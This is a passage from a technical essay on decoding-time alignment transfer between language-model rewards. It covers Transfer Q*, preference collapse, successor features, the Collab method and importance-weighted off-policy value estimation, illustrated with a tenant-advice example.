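The last column assumes that the baseline's extra compliments came entirely from r_B. If they were an accident of training, π_T would keep them. Equation 17 also counts the target reward r_T twice, so its errors gain weight as the old reward's errors disappear.

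Using π_T as the prior requires estimating its token probabilities. The probability of each token under π_T is its baseline probability times the average of exp((r_T − r_B)/β) over the baseline's continuations from that token, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The importance weight uses the same average as its normaliser. An implementation that computed this average properly could therefore also correct the prior with little extra computation, though the estimate would be only as reliable as the sampled continuations.

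### Tokens that the baseline never proposes

Transfer Q* scores only a few candidate tokens, all drawn from the baseline. Other methods have the same limit. For example, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) steers with a value function but scores only the top k tokens proposed by the model being steered.

Suppose the baseline gives only 0.5% probability to the token that would begin a clarifying question. If the method draws ten tokens independently, that token has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰) of appearing at least once. If the method instead takes the ten most likely tokens, that token is either always or never included, depending on its rank. The method computes values only for the tokens it considers, so it can't choose an excluded token, however high its value would be.

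This limit is stricter than the one the prior imposes. If a question is worth 1 and advice 0.5, steering over the whole vocabulary gives the question a probability of 3.6% at α = 0.25 and 99% at α = 0.05. With ten draws, that probability can't exceed 5% at any α. An even chance of seeing the token takes about 140 draws, which would raise the number of tokens discarded for a 200-token response to nearly 3 million. The limit applies to one position at a time, and a question can begin with several different words or come later in the reply, so the real chance of getting one is somewhat better than 5%.

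One model can propose tokens while another weights them. If the reference model begins a question 30% of the time, ten draws from it would include at least one question 97% of the time. But if the score still contains the baseline's log-probability, the question starts with a log-odds deficit of 5.3, and α must reach about 0.09 for steering to give it an even chance.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, studied how the reference model's probabilities carry over in ordinary alignment training. They show that, for a pair of responses, the aligned model's relative preference is proportional to the reference model's preference times the reward's. Suppose people prefer one answer 70% to 30%, the reward reflects this perfectly, and the reference model favours the same answer 90% to 10%. At β = 1, when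 the aligned model gives one of these two answers, it gives the preferred one about 95% of the time, a more lopsided split than that of either the reward or the reference model. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, no finite reward can make the aligned model produce it. They call this extreme preference collapse, and show that replacing the Kullback–Leibler penalty with others in the same family of divergences doesn't prevent it.

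The formula applies directly to steering, with the baseline in place of the reference model. The experiments are weaker evidence. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B on a public dataset of 112,000 preference examples, then measured how far each model's relative probabilities for pairs of responses diverged from the reward model's preferences. Standard training gave a divergence of 2.23 for Llama and 1.16 for OPT. A modified penalty, which encourages varied output among responses that are plausible under the reference model, lowered these to 1.57 and 0.68.

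The reference models' preferences were mostly close to 0% or 100%, as the theory of collapse requires. But a long response has a far lower probability than a short one, so these extremes may largely reflect length, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The standard Llama model also differed little from its reference, with a divergence of just 0.01, so its score of 2.23 mostly reflects the model before alignment.

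The experiments also show why nobody can simply drop the prior, since the same probabilities encode both its biases and its grammar. When Xiao and colleagues removed the reference model from the penalty, OPT's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, rose from about 7 to 2,344.

### When to start from the reference model

Using the reference model as the prior removes the habits, good and bad, that alignment added and the target reward r_T doesn't score. For example, if the baseline learned not to suggest threatening the landlord, and the charity's reward doesn't score threats, that restraint is lost along with the compliments. The choice of prior therefore depends on whether these unscored habits are mostly good or mostly bad, which one can check by reading samples from both models.

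The reference model must also write well enough to steer. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) reports encouraging results from steering models with no alignment at all. Reward-guided decoding raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 8.8 to 44.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following. Across five pairs of models, however, steering raised similarity to the post-trained counterparts only from 0.256 to 0.385, so the steered models still lacked much of what alignment normally teaches. The proof that exact, unweighted values make the steered text at least as good as the baseline's under r_T also assumes that steering starts from the baseline, so its guarantee does not apply when steering starts from the reference model.

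Multiplying the square roots of the two models' probabilities gives an intermediate prior. This halves the weight of the old reward, and compliments then appear 29% of the time when the target reward neither favors nor penalizes them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, argue for similar flexibility in the starting model, because models differ in how far guidance can steer them and no fixed starting model suits every preference. They merge weights to build a new starting model for each preference. Mixing token probabilities can also damage the text. In *EMORL* (2025), a combination of several models' token predictions scored only 0.16 for fluency.

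For a narrow target like the charity's, the reference model looks like the better prior if it already follows instructions and its unscored behaviour is acceptable. If it readily produces harmful text that r_T wouldn't catch, the baseline's compliments are the lesser problem. Researchers could measure this tradeoff by running Transfer Q* with each prior, keeping everything else the same, and counting specific habits, but no one seems to have published such a test.

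## Flaws carried by the baseline's continuations

Choosing a better prior doesn't change the value estimate, which is the other part of the score. Transfer Q* gets this estimate by having the baseline finish the response and evaluating the result with the target reward r_T. Without an importance weight, the average of these rewards is Q^{π_B}, which measures how good the response would be if the baseline finished it rather than how good it could become.

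Suppose the charity's baseline is equally likely to begin a clarifying question or to answer the tenant directly. Once it has begun a question, the best way to finish is to ask where the tenant lives, which scores 1.0. The baseline finishes that way only 20% of the time. Its other questions are pointless and score 0, so its questions average 0.2. Its direct answers average 0.6, and the best one scores only 0.7 because the model has to guess which country's law applies. The table gives the probability that the steered model begins a question.

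| Values used for steering | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's endings (question 0.2, direct answer 0.6) | 40% | 2% |
| Best endings (question 1.0, direct answer 0.7) | 57% | 95% |

The estimate of 0.2 correctly predicts what the baseline would do. It contains no sampling error, so a thousand more continuations would not change it.

But the baseline's estimate of 0.2 is a poor prediction of how the steered model would do. If the response began with a question, steering would act again at the next choice, and at α = 0.1 it would pick the useful question almost every time. The steered model would therefore get a reward of about 1 from this opening, but it avoids the opening because the baseline would get 0.2.

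If the baseline fell 0.3 short of the best ending after every opening, the steered probabilities would not change, because they depend only on the differences in value between openings. Here it falls 0.8 short after a question and 0.1 short after a direct answer. This difference of 0.7 makes the odds of a question over a direct answer too low by a factor of about 2 at α = 1 and about 1,100 at α = 0.1.

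A flaw in the continuations affects the value estimates only if it changes the score under r_T. If r_T penalises the flaw, every opening that tends to lead to it loses value, and steering avoids those openings even when a good ending exists. This can make the baseline's weakness worse. For example, if the baseline asks questions badly, the steered model may ask fewer of them. If the flaw doesn't change the score, it still reaches the text through the prior.

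A checker for step-by-step reasoning also depends on another model if its training labels record how often that model's completions reach the right answer. A correct step gets a low score if the other model usually makes mistakes after it, and a faulty step gets a high score if that model usually corrects the error.

Transfer Q* comes closest to measuring this effect in its run without importance weights, which Chakraborty and colleagues found subpar on their synthetic targets.

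### The improvement guarantee

With unweighted continuations, steering from the baseline with exact values is still guaranteed not to lower the expected target reward below the baseline's. The proof takes four steps.

1. At any point in the text, the baseline's expected reward is the average of Q^{π_B}(s, z) over the tokens z, weighted by the baseline's probabilities.
2. Steering multiplies each probability by exp(Q^{π_B}(s, z)/α). This moves probability from tokens with lower values to tokens with higher ones, so the average can't fall.
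3. A model that steers the first token and then leaves the rest to the baseline therefore earns at least as much as the baseline alone.
4. Steering the second token too can't lower the reward either, because step 2 applies wherever the first token led. The same holds for the third token and all later ones.

This is a version of the policy improvement theorem, a result of Richard Bellman's. The guarantee also holds if the model always takes the token with the highest value, but it can fail if the model takes the token with the highest sum of Q/α and log-probability.

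The theorem assumes exact values, which is a demanding condition. If each estimate can be wrong by up to e, each steered token can lose up to 2e. With errors of up to 0.01 over 200 tokens, the bound on the total loss is 4, which makes the guarantee worthless when rewards run from 0 to 1. Errors may partly cancel in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

More importantly, the guarantee covers only what r_T measures. Suppose the baseline has two equally likely openings. Replies that start with the first earn an average target reward of 0.7, but half of them also tell the tenant to hold back next month's rent, which could lead to eviction. Replies that start with the second average 0.6, and none include that instruction. The charity's reward neither rewards nor penalizes the instruction. At α = 0.1, steering raises the probability of the first opening from 50% to 73%. The average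 target reward rises from 0.65 to 0.67, as guaranteed, but the share of replies with the dangerous instruction also rises, from 25% to 37%.

### When the old and new rewards are close

Being no worse than the baseline helps little if the baseline does badly on the new task. How badly it can do depends on how far the two rewards differ. Suppose that r_T and r_B differ by at most ε on every response, and that the baseline is the exact optimum for r_B at penalty β. Let π* be the policy that always writes the response with the highest r_T.

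1. Switching rewards costs at most ε, so π*'s expected r_T is at most its expected r_B plus ε.
2. The baseline maximises expected r_B minus β times its divergence from the reference model. So π*'s expected r_B exceeds the baseline's by at most β·KL(π*‖π_ref).
3. Switching back costs at most another ε, so the baseline's expected r_B is at most its expected r_T plus ε.

Adding these up gives

baseline's shortfall on r_T ≤ β·KL(π*‖π_ref) + 2ε.

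The same limit applies to a model steered with exact, unweighted values because of the improvement guarantee. The limit's first term is the one from direct transfer, and the second is the penalty for using a model with another reward.

The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose the old reward gives an idle question 0.51 and a useful one 0.49, while the target reward gives them 0 and 1. The two rewards differ by 0.51 on each question, so ε is 0.51. A baseline trained with a very small β almost always asks the idle question, so it loses nearly 1 point of target reward, which is close to 2ε.

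Adding a constant to every score changes no preference, so one can shift r_B to match r_T as closely as possible before measuring ε. After the best shift, 2ε equals the difference between the largest and smallest values of r_T − r_B. If the old reward is the target plus a bonus of 0.3 for compliments, the extra shortfall is therefore at most 0.3. For two separately trained reward models, the bound is probably much looser, because ε covers every possible response, including strange text on which their scores may differ greatly.

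A tighter version replaces 2ε with the average of r_T − r_B over the best responses minus its average over the baseline's responses. The second average is easy to estimate by sampling from the baseline. The first requires examples of very good responses, which people could write for a few hundred prompts.

The bound also applies after any given opening, with the divergence computed over endings only. This is why even a lender with the right reward can undervalue a clarifying question. If the reference model asks the useful question 20% of the time, the divergence is 1.6, so at β = 0.5 the baseline's value can be up to 0.8 below the best. The true shortfall is 0.35. The bound allows the largest errors for openings whose good endings are rare in the reference model.

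### Successor features

Research on transfer in reinforcement learning has studied this problem for longer, mostly in simulated mazes and robots. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, separated what a policy does from how a reward scores it. They assume that each reward is a weighted sum of features,

r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_d w_d,

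where φ lists d measurable properties of a step and w gives the weight of each. Several tasks can share the same features and differ only in w. In one of their illustrations, an animal values food and water differently depending on whether it is hungry or thirsty.

The successor features of a policy, ψ^π(s, z), are the totals of each feature that the policy is expected to accumulate after taking action z in state s. In general, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. Because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages,

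Q^π(s, z) = ψ^π(s, z) · w.

For a language model rewarded only at the end of a response, ψ is the average feature list of the finished responses. Suppose the features are correctness and friendliness, and the baseline's endings average (0.2, 0.9) after a question and (0.6, 0.4) after a direct answer. The same set of continuations then gives values for any weighting of the two features.

| Weights (correctness, friendliness) | Question | Direct answer |
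|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 1.0 |

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the same construction for text. It estimates a separate value for each objective, such as helpfulness or safety, and combines the values with weights. It sets the weights at each decoding step through a game in which one player picks the text and the other picks the weights that give that text the lowest score. Every value is estimated as if the reference model will finish the response, so the values all reflect that model's tendencies, whatever the weights.

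The second idea of Barreto and colleagues, generalised policy improvement, uses several old policies together. For each action, it takes the highest value that any of the old policies would achieve afterwards, and then picks the action for which this is greatest:

π(s) = the z that maximises max_i Q^{π_i}(s, z).

Suppose a second old policy, trained to conduct intake interviews, averages 0.9 after a question but only 0.3 after a direct answer. The rule uses the higher average for each option, so it values the question at 0.9 and the direct answer at 0.6, the first policy's average, and begins a question. It makes the same comparison at every later step. If no old policy is best everywhere, the combination can outperform all of them.

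Barreto and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as good as every old one, apart from a penalty of 2e/(1−γ) for value estimates that are wrong by up to e. They also bound its distance from the best possible policy for the new task:

shortfall ≤ (2/(1−γ)) · (φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + e).

Here φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector, and min_j ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest old ones. Their product limits how much the new reward can differ from the nearest old reward on any step, so this is the counterpart of the 2ε bound. There is no β term because the old policies are optimal for their tasks. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because there is a reward at every step. If a response receives a single reward at the end, the factor does not apply to the difference between the new and old rewards, though estimation errors can still accumulate with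 length.

In their experiments, an agent in a simulated four-room maze collected three kinds of object whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 consecutive tasks. Successor features with generalised policy improvement more than doubled the average return of an earlier method that also reused old policies. That earlier method earned about twice as much as learning each task from scratch. A simulated robotic arm trained to reach 4 targets also improved on 8 others that it had never practised. These results make reuse plausible for language models, but the experiments didn't test it in them.

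### Qualities outside the features

If two endings have the same features, they have the same value under every choice of w. A critic built on correctness and friendliness can't distinguish a reply that tells the tenant to hold back rent from one that doesn't. Someone who discovers the problem later can't fix it by changing the weights. They must add a feature and either rescore the old continuations, if they were saved, or sample new ones.

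*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) makes this precise by extending the bound to rewards that the features fit only approximately. The loss has three parts: the distance to the nearest old task, the error in the estimated successor features, and the part of the reward that no weighting of φ can express. Using more baselines can reduce the first part but not the third.

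The critic can also record a feature in the wrong form. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) gives the example of a reward that peaks at a preferred value of a feature and falls on either side. Suppose the charity wants replies of about 100 words and the critic records only average length. After one opening, the baseline always writes 100 words, while after another it writes 20 words half the time and 180 the other half. Both average 100, so the critic scores them the same whatever weight is put on length. It could distinguish them if it also recorded average squared length.

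Barreto and colleagues regard the assumption that r = φ · w as unrestrictive, because one can always include the reward itself among the features. This helps only if somebody knows the new reward when collecting the features, and borrowing is useful because the new reward often comes later.

Transfer Q* largely avoids this difficulty because it scores the full text of each continuation with r_T, so the relevant features are those inside the target reward model. The synthetic targets in the Transfer Q* paper altered only a reward model's last layer. This corresponds to changing w while holding φ fixed, which is the easiest case in the theory.

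### Policy dependence

The most direct criticism of successor features is that ψ^π describes what happens under one particular policy, π, while a new reward usually calls for another. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) make this point in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* with two tasks that have the same states and moves and differ only in the reward for two of the moves. The best policies differ at a single state, but the successor features of the state before it also differ, because they record where the policy goes next. The value of starting a clarifying question depends on the lender's later choices in the same way.

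They tested the idea in a grid of 10 by 10 cells, where an agent had to reach a goal.

- When the goal moved by one cell at a time, keeping the old successor features sped up learning considerably.
- When the goal moved between the four corners and the agent returned to random exploration after each move, episodes averaged 34.5 steps, compared with 99.5 for a standard method without successor features.
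- When the goal moved between corners but exploration stayed fixed at 30% random moves, the agent learned the first task and then ran into the 200-step limit on the next. It did well again only when a goal similar to the first returned.

Lehnert and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that successor features are unsuitable for transfer between tasks with different best policies. Their agent kept one set of successor features and had to keep relearning it, whereas Barreto and colleagues store a set for each old policy and combine them. Lehnert's second experiment also shows large gains even though the best policy changes. But the central point is right, and storing more policies only reduces the problem, because an old policy's value under the new reward can be exactly correct and still be a poor guide to what a better policy would achieve.

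Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) concede in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that good successor features for an old policy in principle give no information about those of the new task's solution. They therefore make the policy an input to the network. They identify each policy by the reward weights z for which it is optimal, and train one network to predict ψ(s, a, z) for many values of z. For a new task with reward weights w, setting z = w gives a prediction for a policy that nobody has trained.

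The distance to the nearest old task then disappears from the bound, but the network has to predict ψ for a policy that was not in its training data, and its error can be large. Borsa and colleagues can guard against this by applying generalised policy improvement to the old policies and the predicted one together. But the bound uses the worst estimation error in the set, and one overestimated policy can determine the choice of action.

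Some other methods, such as forward–backward representations, don't use a fixed feature list. Forward–backward representations, which Di Ventura and colleagues also review, learn to predict how often a policy will visit each future state, then extract a policy for whatever reward is given. In theory, they can represent any reward. However, *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) notes that with d internal dimensions, both they and the fixed-feature approach are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. In a small maze experiment, Di Ventura and colleagues found that the methods they compared had similar total errors, but from different sources.

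*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) allows the environment to change as well as the reward. Its bound adds a term for the mismatch between the old and new environments, and reduces to the bound of Barreto and colleagues when the environments are the same. On a grid benchmark with unseen combinations of rewards and environments, its method chose the right action 93.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features. A single written response doesn't need this extension, because appending a token always has the same effect. A conversation might need it, because the tenant's answer to a clarifying question is part of the environment, and the charity's tenants may answer differently from the people in the lender's training data.

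Language-model decoding has no established counterpart to any of these replies. A close one would be a critic trained on continuations from many aligned models, with each model's reward weights as an input. The rewards would have to share known features, which developers seldom document when they publish models.

### Choosing among several baselines

*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) is a clear counterpart to generalised policy improvement. At each token, it steers with several aligned models at once, without needing to know the rewards behind them.

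1. Each model j proposes a set of likely next tokens, ten in the experiments.
2. For each proposal z, model j finishes the response, and the target reward scores the result. This estimates Q^{π_j}(s, z).
3. The method subtracts α · KL(π_j‖π_ref), a penalty for how far model j's probabilities at this point lie from the reference model's.
4. It appends the token with the highest result across all the models.

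All the models then continue from the extended text, so one model may begin a sentence and another finish it.

The penalty is the same for every token that a given model proposes, so it affects which model is selected but not how that model's tokens rank against each other. Once a token has been proposed, it isn't penalized further for having a low probability. The baseline's habits enter through the proposed tokens and the continuations, not through log-probabilities as in Transfer Q*. A baseline that opens 60% of its replies with a compliment therefore has less influence on the result here, provided that it also proposes another opening.

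Collab's value estimates still depend on which model writes the continuation. Each estimate assumes that one model will finish the response alone, although Collab may switch models at the next token. A fully consistent rule would account for later switches, but computing it is infeasible for language models, and the paper's appendix calls the rule Collab uses instead a "crude proxy". If every lender handles clarifying questions badly, even the highest of their values for asking one is low, so Collab avoids questions just as a single lender would.

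The paper's theorem limits the shortfall on the target reward to

min_j [δ_j + α · KL(π_j‖π_ref)] + β · KL(π*‖π_ref),

where δ_j is the largest difference between the target and model j's hidden reward. Having more lenders helps if one of them has a reward closer to the target. But the proof incurs δ_j twice, once for switching from the target to model j's reward and once for switching back, and the printed result keeps only one. The correct term is 2δ_j, in agreement with the 2ε bound. The earlier example with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 breaks the printed version when α and β are small, because the loss is nearly 1 while δ is 0.51. The proof also assumes without a separate argument that switching does at least as well as each single model after subtracting the penalties. Barreto and colleagues proved this for values without penalties.

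Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues tested Collab in seven setups, each with two models of about 7 billion parameters, such as Zephyr, Starling and Dolphin. The target was a separate reward model built on Mistral-7B. They mainly compared Collab with each of the two models used alone, with what the paper describes as state-of-the-art decoding, for which it cites Transfer Q*. A third alternative sampled ordinary responses from the individual models and kept the one with the highest target reward. GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts, and the table gives the range of Collab's win-or-tie rates.

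| Rival | Berkeley Nectar (4 setups) | HH-RLHF (3 setups) |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 60–72% | 57–64% |
| Second model alone | 55–67% | 59–72% |
| Best of several samples | 61–69% | 50–74% |

Ties again count as wins, so the 50% means Collab lost half of those comparisons. In the other setups, its advantage looks real but moderate. Collab also had the highest average target reward throughout, but this is weaker evidence because Collab used the same reward to choose its tokens.

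A further test supports the theory more directly. Switching between two similar models gave poor results, but switching between two dissimilar ones gave a clear improvement, and the average reward kept rising as the researchers added more dissimilar models. Generalised policy improvement predicts this, since a second model helps only where its continuations are better than the first's. The test doesn't show whether the gains came from avoiding one model's flaws or from combining different skills.

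The printed samples include both successes and failures. Each model alone gives a wrong answer when asked how many eggs 9 chickens lay in 9 days if 1.5 chickens lay 1.5 eggs in 1.5 days, while Collab correctly answers 54. In another sample, a person asks about legal options for taking a hallucinogenic drug with a shaman. The model tuned for helpfulness asks what kind of information the person wants, and the model tuned for harmlessness warns about the law. Collab's response includes the legal warning but not the clarifying question.

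## Correcting the continuations by reweighting them

The baseline's continuations show what the baseline would write next, but steering toward r_T requires the value under a model optimized for r_T. Estimating one policy's value from samples that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. Jiang and Li (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that it is usually used because running the new policy would be expensive, risky or unethical, as with an untried medical treatment. In indirect Transfer Q*, the new policy, π_T, can't be run because nobody has trained it.

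### The weighted average

Let p be the text so far plus one candidate token, and let τ be a continuation from there. Multiplying and dividing by the baseline's probabilities turns an average over π_T's continuations into an average over the baseline's:

Q^{π_T}(p) = Σ_τ π_T(τ|p) r_T(τ) = Σ_τ π_B(τ|p) w(τ) r_T(τ), with w(τ) = π_T(τ|p)/π_B(τ|p).

If both models are exact optima for their rewards, the reference model cancels and the weight becomes

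w(τ) = exp(d(τ)/β)/N(p),

where d = r_T − r_B and N(p) is the average of exp(d/β) over the baseline's continuations of p. Dividing by N(p) makes the weights average 1 after every prefix. The correction is exact under four conditions.

1. The baseline must give some probability to every continuation that π_T might write. A language model gives every token a positive probability, but common sampling settings discard the unlikely ones. Chakraborty and colleagues call the decoding in their comparisons "greedy-based". If they also finished the continuations greedily, those were not random samples, and reweighting them has no statistical basis.
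2. Someone must be able to compute differences in r_B. The baselines in the Transfer Q* paper came from DPO, which fits no separate reward model, so any reward model that stands in for r_B is an approximation.
3. The β in the weight must be the one used to train the baseline. If training used 0.1 and the user assumes 0.5, the reweighted continuations follow π_ref exp(2r_T + 8r_B), and the old reward still counts four times as much as the new one. They also keep whatever reference model the baseline started from.
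4. Each prefix needs its own N(p), because steering compares prefixes with each other.

Computing the weight as exp(r_T/β) · π_ref(τ|p)/π_B(τ|p), rescaled to average 1, removes the need for r_B. This weight undoes everything alignment changed, including accidental changes such as a closing proverb that r_B never rewarded. It requires the token probabilities of both models, and small differences between them add up over a long response.

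### How many continuations the correction needs

When the weights are uneven, a few continuations dominate the average. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how much this happens. It equals the number of continuations if all the weights are equal, and falls to about 1 if a single weight is much larger than the rest combined.

If d/β is normally distributed across the baseline's continuations with standard deviation σ, about exp(σ²) of them provide as much information as one continuation from π_T. That is about 55 continuations at σ = 2 and 8,100 at σ = 3. At β = 0.1, σ reaches 3 when r_T − r_B has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A low β therefore makes a lender much harder to correct in indirect transfer, even though it helps in direct transfer.

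Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting about exp(KL(π_T‖π_B)) samples are necessary and sufficient. For the normal case, this gives only 7 samples at σ = 2 and 90 at σ = 3. These counts are smaller than those based on the variance of the weights because the two methods use different standards of accuracy. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) ties the variance-based count to accuracy across a whole class of quantities when that variance is finite. The KL-based count is a threshold on a logarithmic scale, so the number needed in practice can be several times higher.

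The theorem, as stated in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026), also shows how estimates fail below the threshold. An average from far too few samples usually comes out too low because it misses the rare samples with large weights. Uncorrected continuations also undervalue openings whose good endings are rare, so a correction with too few samples tends to repeat the error it was meant to fix.

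### What happens to each flaw

Suppose the model has begun to answer the tenant and can end with either a careful answer or praise and a confident guess. The target reward gives the careful answer 0.8 and the guess 0.2. The old reward gives the guess one point more than the careful answer. If the reference model guesses 40% of the time, a baseline aligned at β = 0.2 guesses 99% of the time, while π_T would guess 3% of the time. The value under π_T is 0.78, but the baseline's endings have an average target reward of 0.21.

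A careful answer gets a weight of about 97, and a guess gets about 0.03. In theory, this reweighting removes the reward hack. But the baseline oversamples guesses, which then count for almost nothing, so about 94 of its continuations carry as much information as one from π_T. The baseline gives a careful answer only 1% of the time, so ten continuations include none about 90% of the time. If the method divides by the sum of the sampled weights (self-normalising), its estimate is 0.2 when the sample has no careful answer and about 0.8 when it has at least one.

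The effective sample size does not reveal this. When all ten continuations are guesses, they have equal weights, so the effective sample size is ten, the maximum. It measures only how evenly the weights are spread across the samples drawn, so it cannot account for endings that were never sampled.

An incomplete record of r_B causes a different error, which more samples don't reduce. The table shows the result with unlimited continuations when the score used for r_B captures only part of the extra point for guessing.

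| Extra points for a guess in the recorded r_B | Guesses after reweighting | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.63 |
| 0 | 83% | 0.30 |

In the last row, the weight still favours careful answers because r_T does, but it doesn't undo the earlier training. A bias that both rewards share cancels in r_T − r_B, so the weight doesn't correct it.

If the baseline never gives a careful answer, reweighting cannot add one. The average then describes the best that π_T could do using only endings the baseline writes. In practice, a sample can also miss endings that the baseline writes rarely. A 95% chance of seeing an ending at least once takes about 300 continuations if its probability is 1%, and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%.

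*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) bounds the true reward lost when one reweights a language model's responses using an imperfect reward, and the bound depends on coverage. The paper measures coverage by averaging π*(y)/π(y) over the responses of the best policy π*, where π is the model that supplied the samples. If there is one best response and π gives it a probability of 1%, the measure is 100. One term of the bound grows roughly with the square root of this measure. The paper steers whole responses rather than tokens, but token-level steering depends on the sampled model in the same way.

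### One continuation per candidate token

Equation 16 and Algorithm 1 in the Transfer Q* paper give different weights. Equation 16 uses the probability ratio for the whole response, and the paper's appendix derives one normaliser per prompt. Algorithm 1 uses the ratio for the continuation alone, which is correct for comparing candidate tokens. The whole-response ratio also multiplies each value by π_T(p)/π_B(p), where p is the opening, so it lowers the value of any opening that the baseline uses more often than π_T would.

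This can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, the old reward gives an idle question 1 and a useful one 0, and the target reward swaps these scores. Suppose both rewards give general advice 0.5, and β = 0.5. If the reference model begins a question 30% of the time, the baseline does so 49% of the time and π_T does so 26% of the time. The table shows the average estimate for each way of computing the weight.

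| Weight | Question | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| No weight | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Self-normalised from one continuation | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| exp(d/β) without a normaliser | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| One normaliser per prompt (Equation 16) | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| One normaliser per prefix | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The question ranks first only in the last row. Algorithm 1 gives the correct ratio, but it uses only one continuation per candidate, which makes the weight 1. Chakraborty and colleagues found that their weighted method beat the unweighted one, so their code presumably computed the weight differently.

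A single sampled continuation is not enough, even when it is weighted with the exact N(p). With the correct values, the published selection rule at α = 1 begins a question every time. With one correctly weighted continuation, the estimate for a question is 19.8 in the 3% of draws that produce a useful question and 0 otherwise, so the rule begins a question only 3% of the time.

The result also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Subtracting 1 from every target score doesn't change any preferences, but a useful question then counts as 0, an idle one as −0.36 and advice as −0.5, so the same rule always begins a question. A method that multiplies one score by one weight can therefore behave in opposite ways with two equivalent reward models.

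Drawing more continuations solves both problems but takes more computation. Here about 13 continuations are as informative as one from π_T. The chance that none of them contains the useful question falls from 72% with ten continuations to 4% with a hundred. Drawing a hundred for each of ten candidates would mean generating and discarding about 20 million tokens to produce a 200-token response. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes exact averages, and describe the extension to finite samples as standard. That description is fair for direct transfer with bounded rewards, but a weight of 20 or 97 makes the sampling error much larger.

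### Doubly robust estimation

Jiang and Li reduce this error by starting from a critic's prediction and using the weights only to correct its mistakes. For a single decision, their estimate is

V̂(p) + w(τ) · (r_T(τ) − R̂(τ)),

where R̂ is the critic's predicted score for a particular ending and V̂ is the average of those predictions under π_T. For longer sequences, they apply the same correction at each step.

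A rough critic might predict 0.9 for a useful question and 0.1 for an idle one. With one continuation, the estimate is then 2.6 if the question is useful and 0.58 if it is idle. The average is still 0.65, but the standard deviation falls from 3.5 to 0.36, so the same accuracy takes about a hundredth as many continuations. In Jiang and Li's simulation of a car climbing a hill, this approach beat plain and self-normalised weighting in all four settings. In a sailing task, self-normalised weighting matched it in two of the four settings.

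"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is right on average, given enough data, if either the weights or the critic is right. This guarantee assumes that we know the new policy's probabilities but may be unsure of the old policy's. Indirect transfer reverses this, because π_B's probabilities are available while π_T's depend on the record of r_B. A hack missing from that record distorts both w and V̂, so even a perfect R̂ does not fix the estimate. Chakraborty and colleagues also call Transfer Q* doubly robust, but they mean that their bound is small if either β is small or the reference model is close to the best policy.

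Jiang and Li also prove a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate for problems, such as text generation, in which the state is the full history and the reward comes at the end. The bound is the sum, over all steps, of the randomness the environment adds times the square of the weight accumulated so far. For a single response to a fixed prompt, the bound is zero, because appending a token has only one possible result and the reward model returns a fixed score. A perfect critic would achieve zero variance, but it would also make the continuations unnecessary. In a conversation, however, the tenant's replies are random, and large weights magnify that randomness.

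### Length and learned critics

The weight of a whole continuation is the product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, matching one continuation from π_T takes about 3 reweighted continuations at 100 tokens, 55 at 400 and 8,100 at 900. Jiang and Li list a version that weights each reward only by the steps before it. This often helps in robotics or games, but it makes no difference for text, where the only reward comes at the end.

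If the weight is exp((r_T − r_B)/β) and both rewards run from 0 to 1, the weights of any two continuations of the same prefix differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β), however long the response. The spread in weights therefore need not grow exponentially with length. The limit is about 55 at β = 0.5, but about 485 million at β = 0.1, which is too large to be useful in practice.

A learned critic might avoid weights by generalising from the prefixes it has seen. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that this can fail even when every policy's value is an exact weighted sum of d known features and the data cover all the features evenly. Any method still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value over H steps, which is about ten billion for 20 features and 10 steps.

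The proof uses a chain of states where, at each step, the policy visits one state that never appears in the data. That state's features combine those of the observed states, scaled so that each step back multiplies the predicted value by √(d/2). A final reward of 0.00001 thus becomes a value of 1 at the start. To tell whether the starting value is 0 or 1, a method must detect a bias of 0.00001 in a noisy final reward.

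The proof requires random rewards or random transitions, and a single response scored by a fixed reward model has neither. If there is no noise and the values are exactly linear, Wang, Foster and Kakade's error formula for a standard estimator gives zero once the data span the features. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out good critics for single responses. It is more relevant when the scores come from people, who disagree, or when the response is part of a conversation. A real critic's values are also never exactly linear, and the resulting fitting errors could grow along the chain in the same way.

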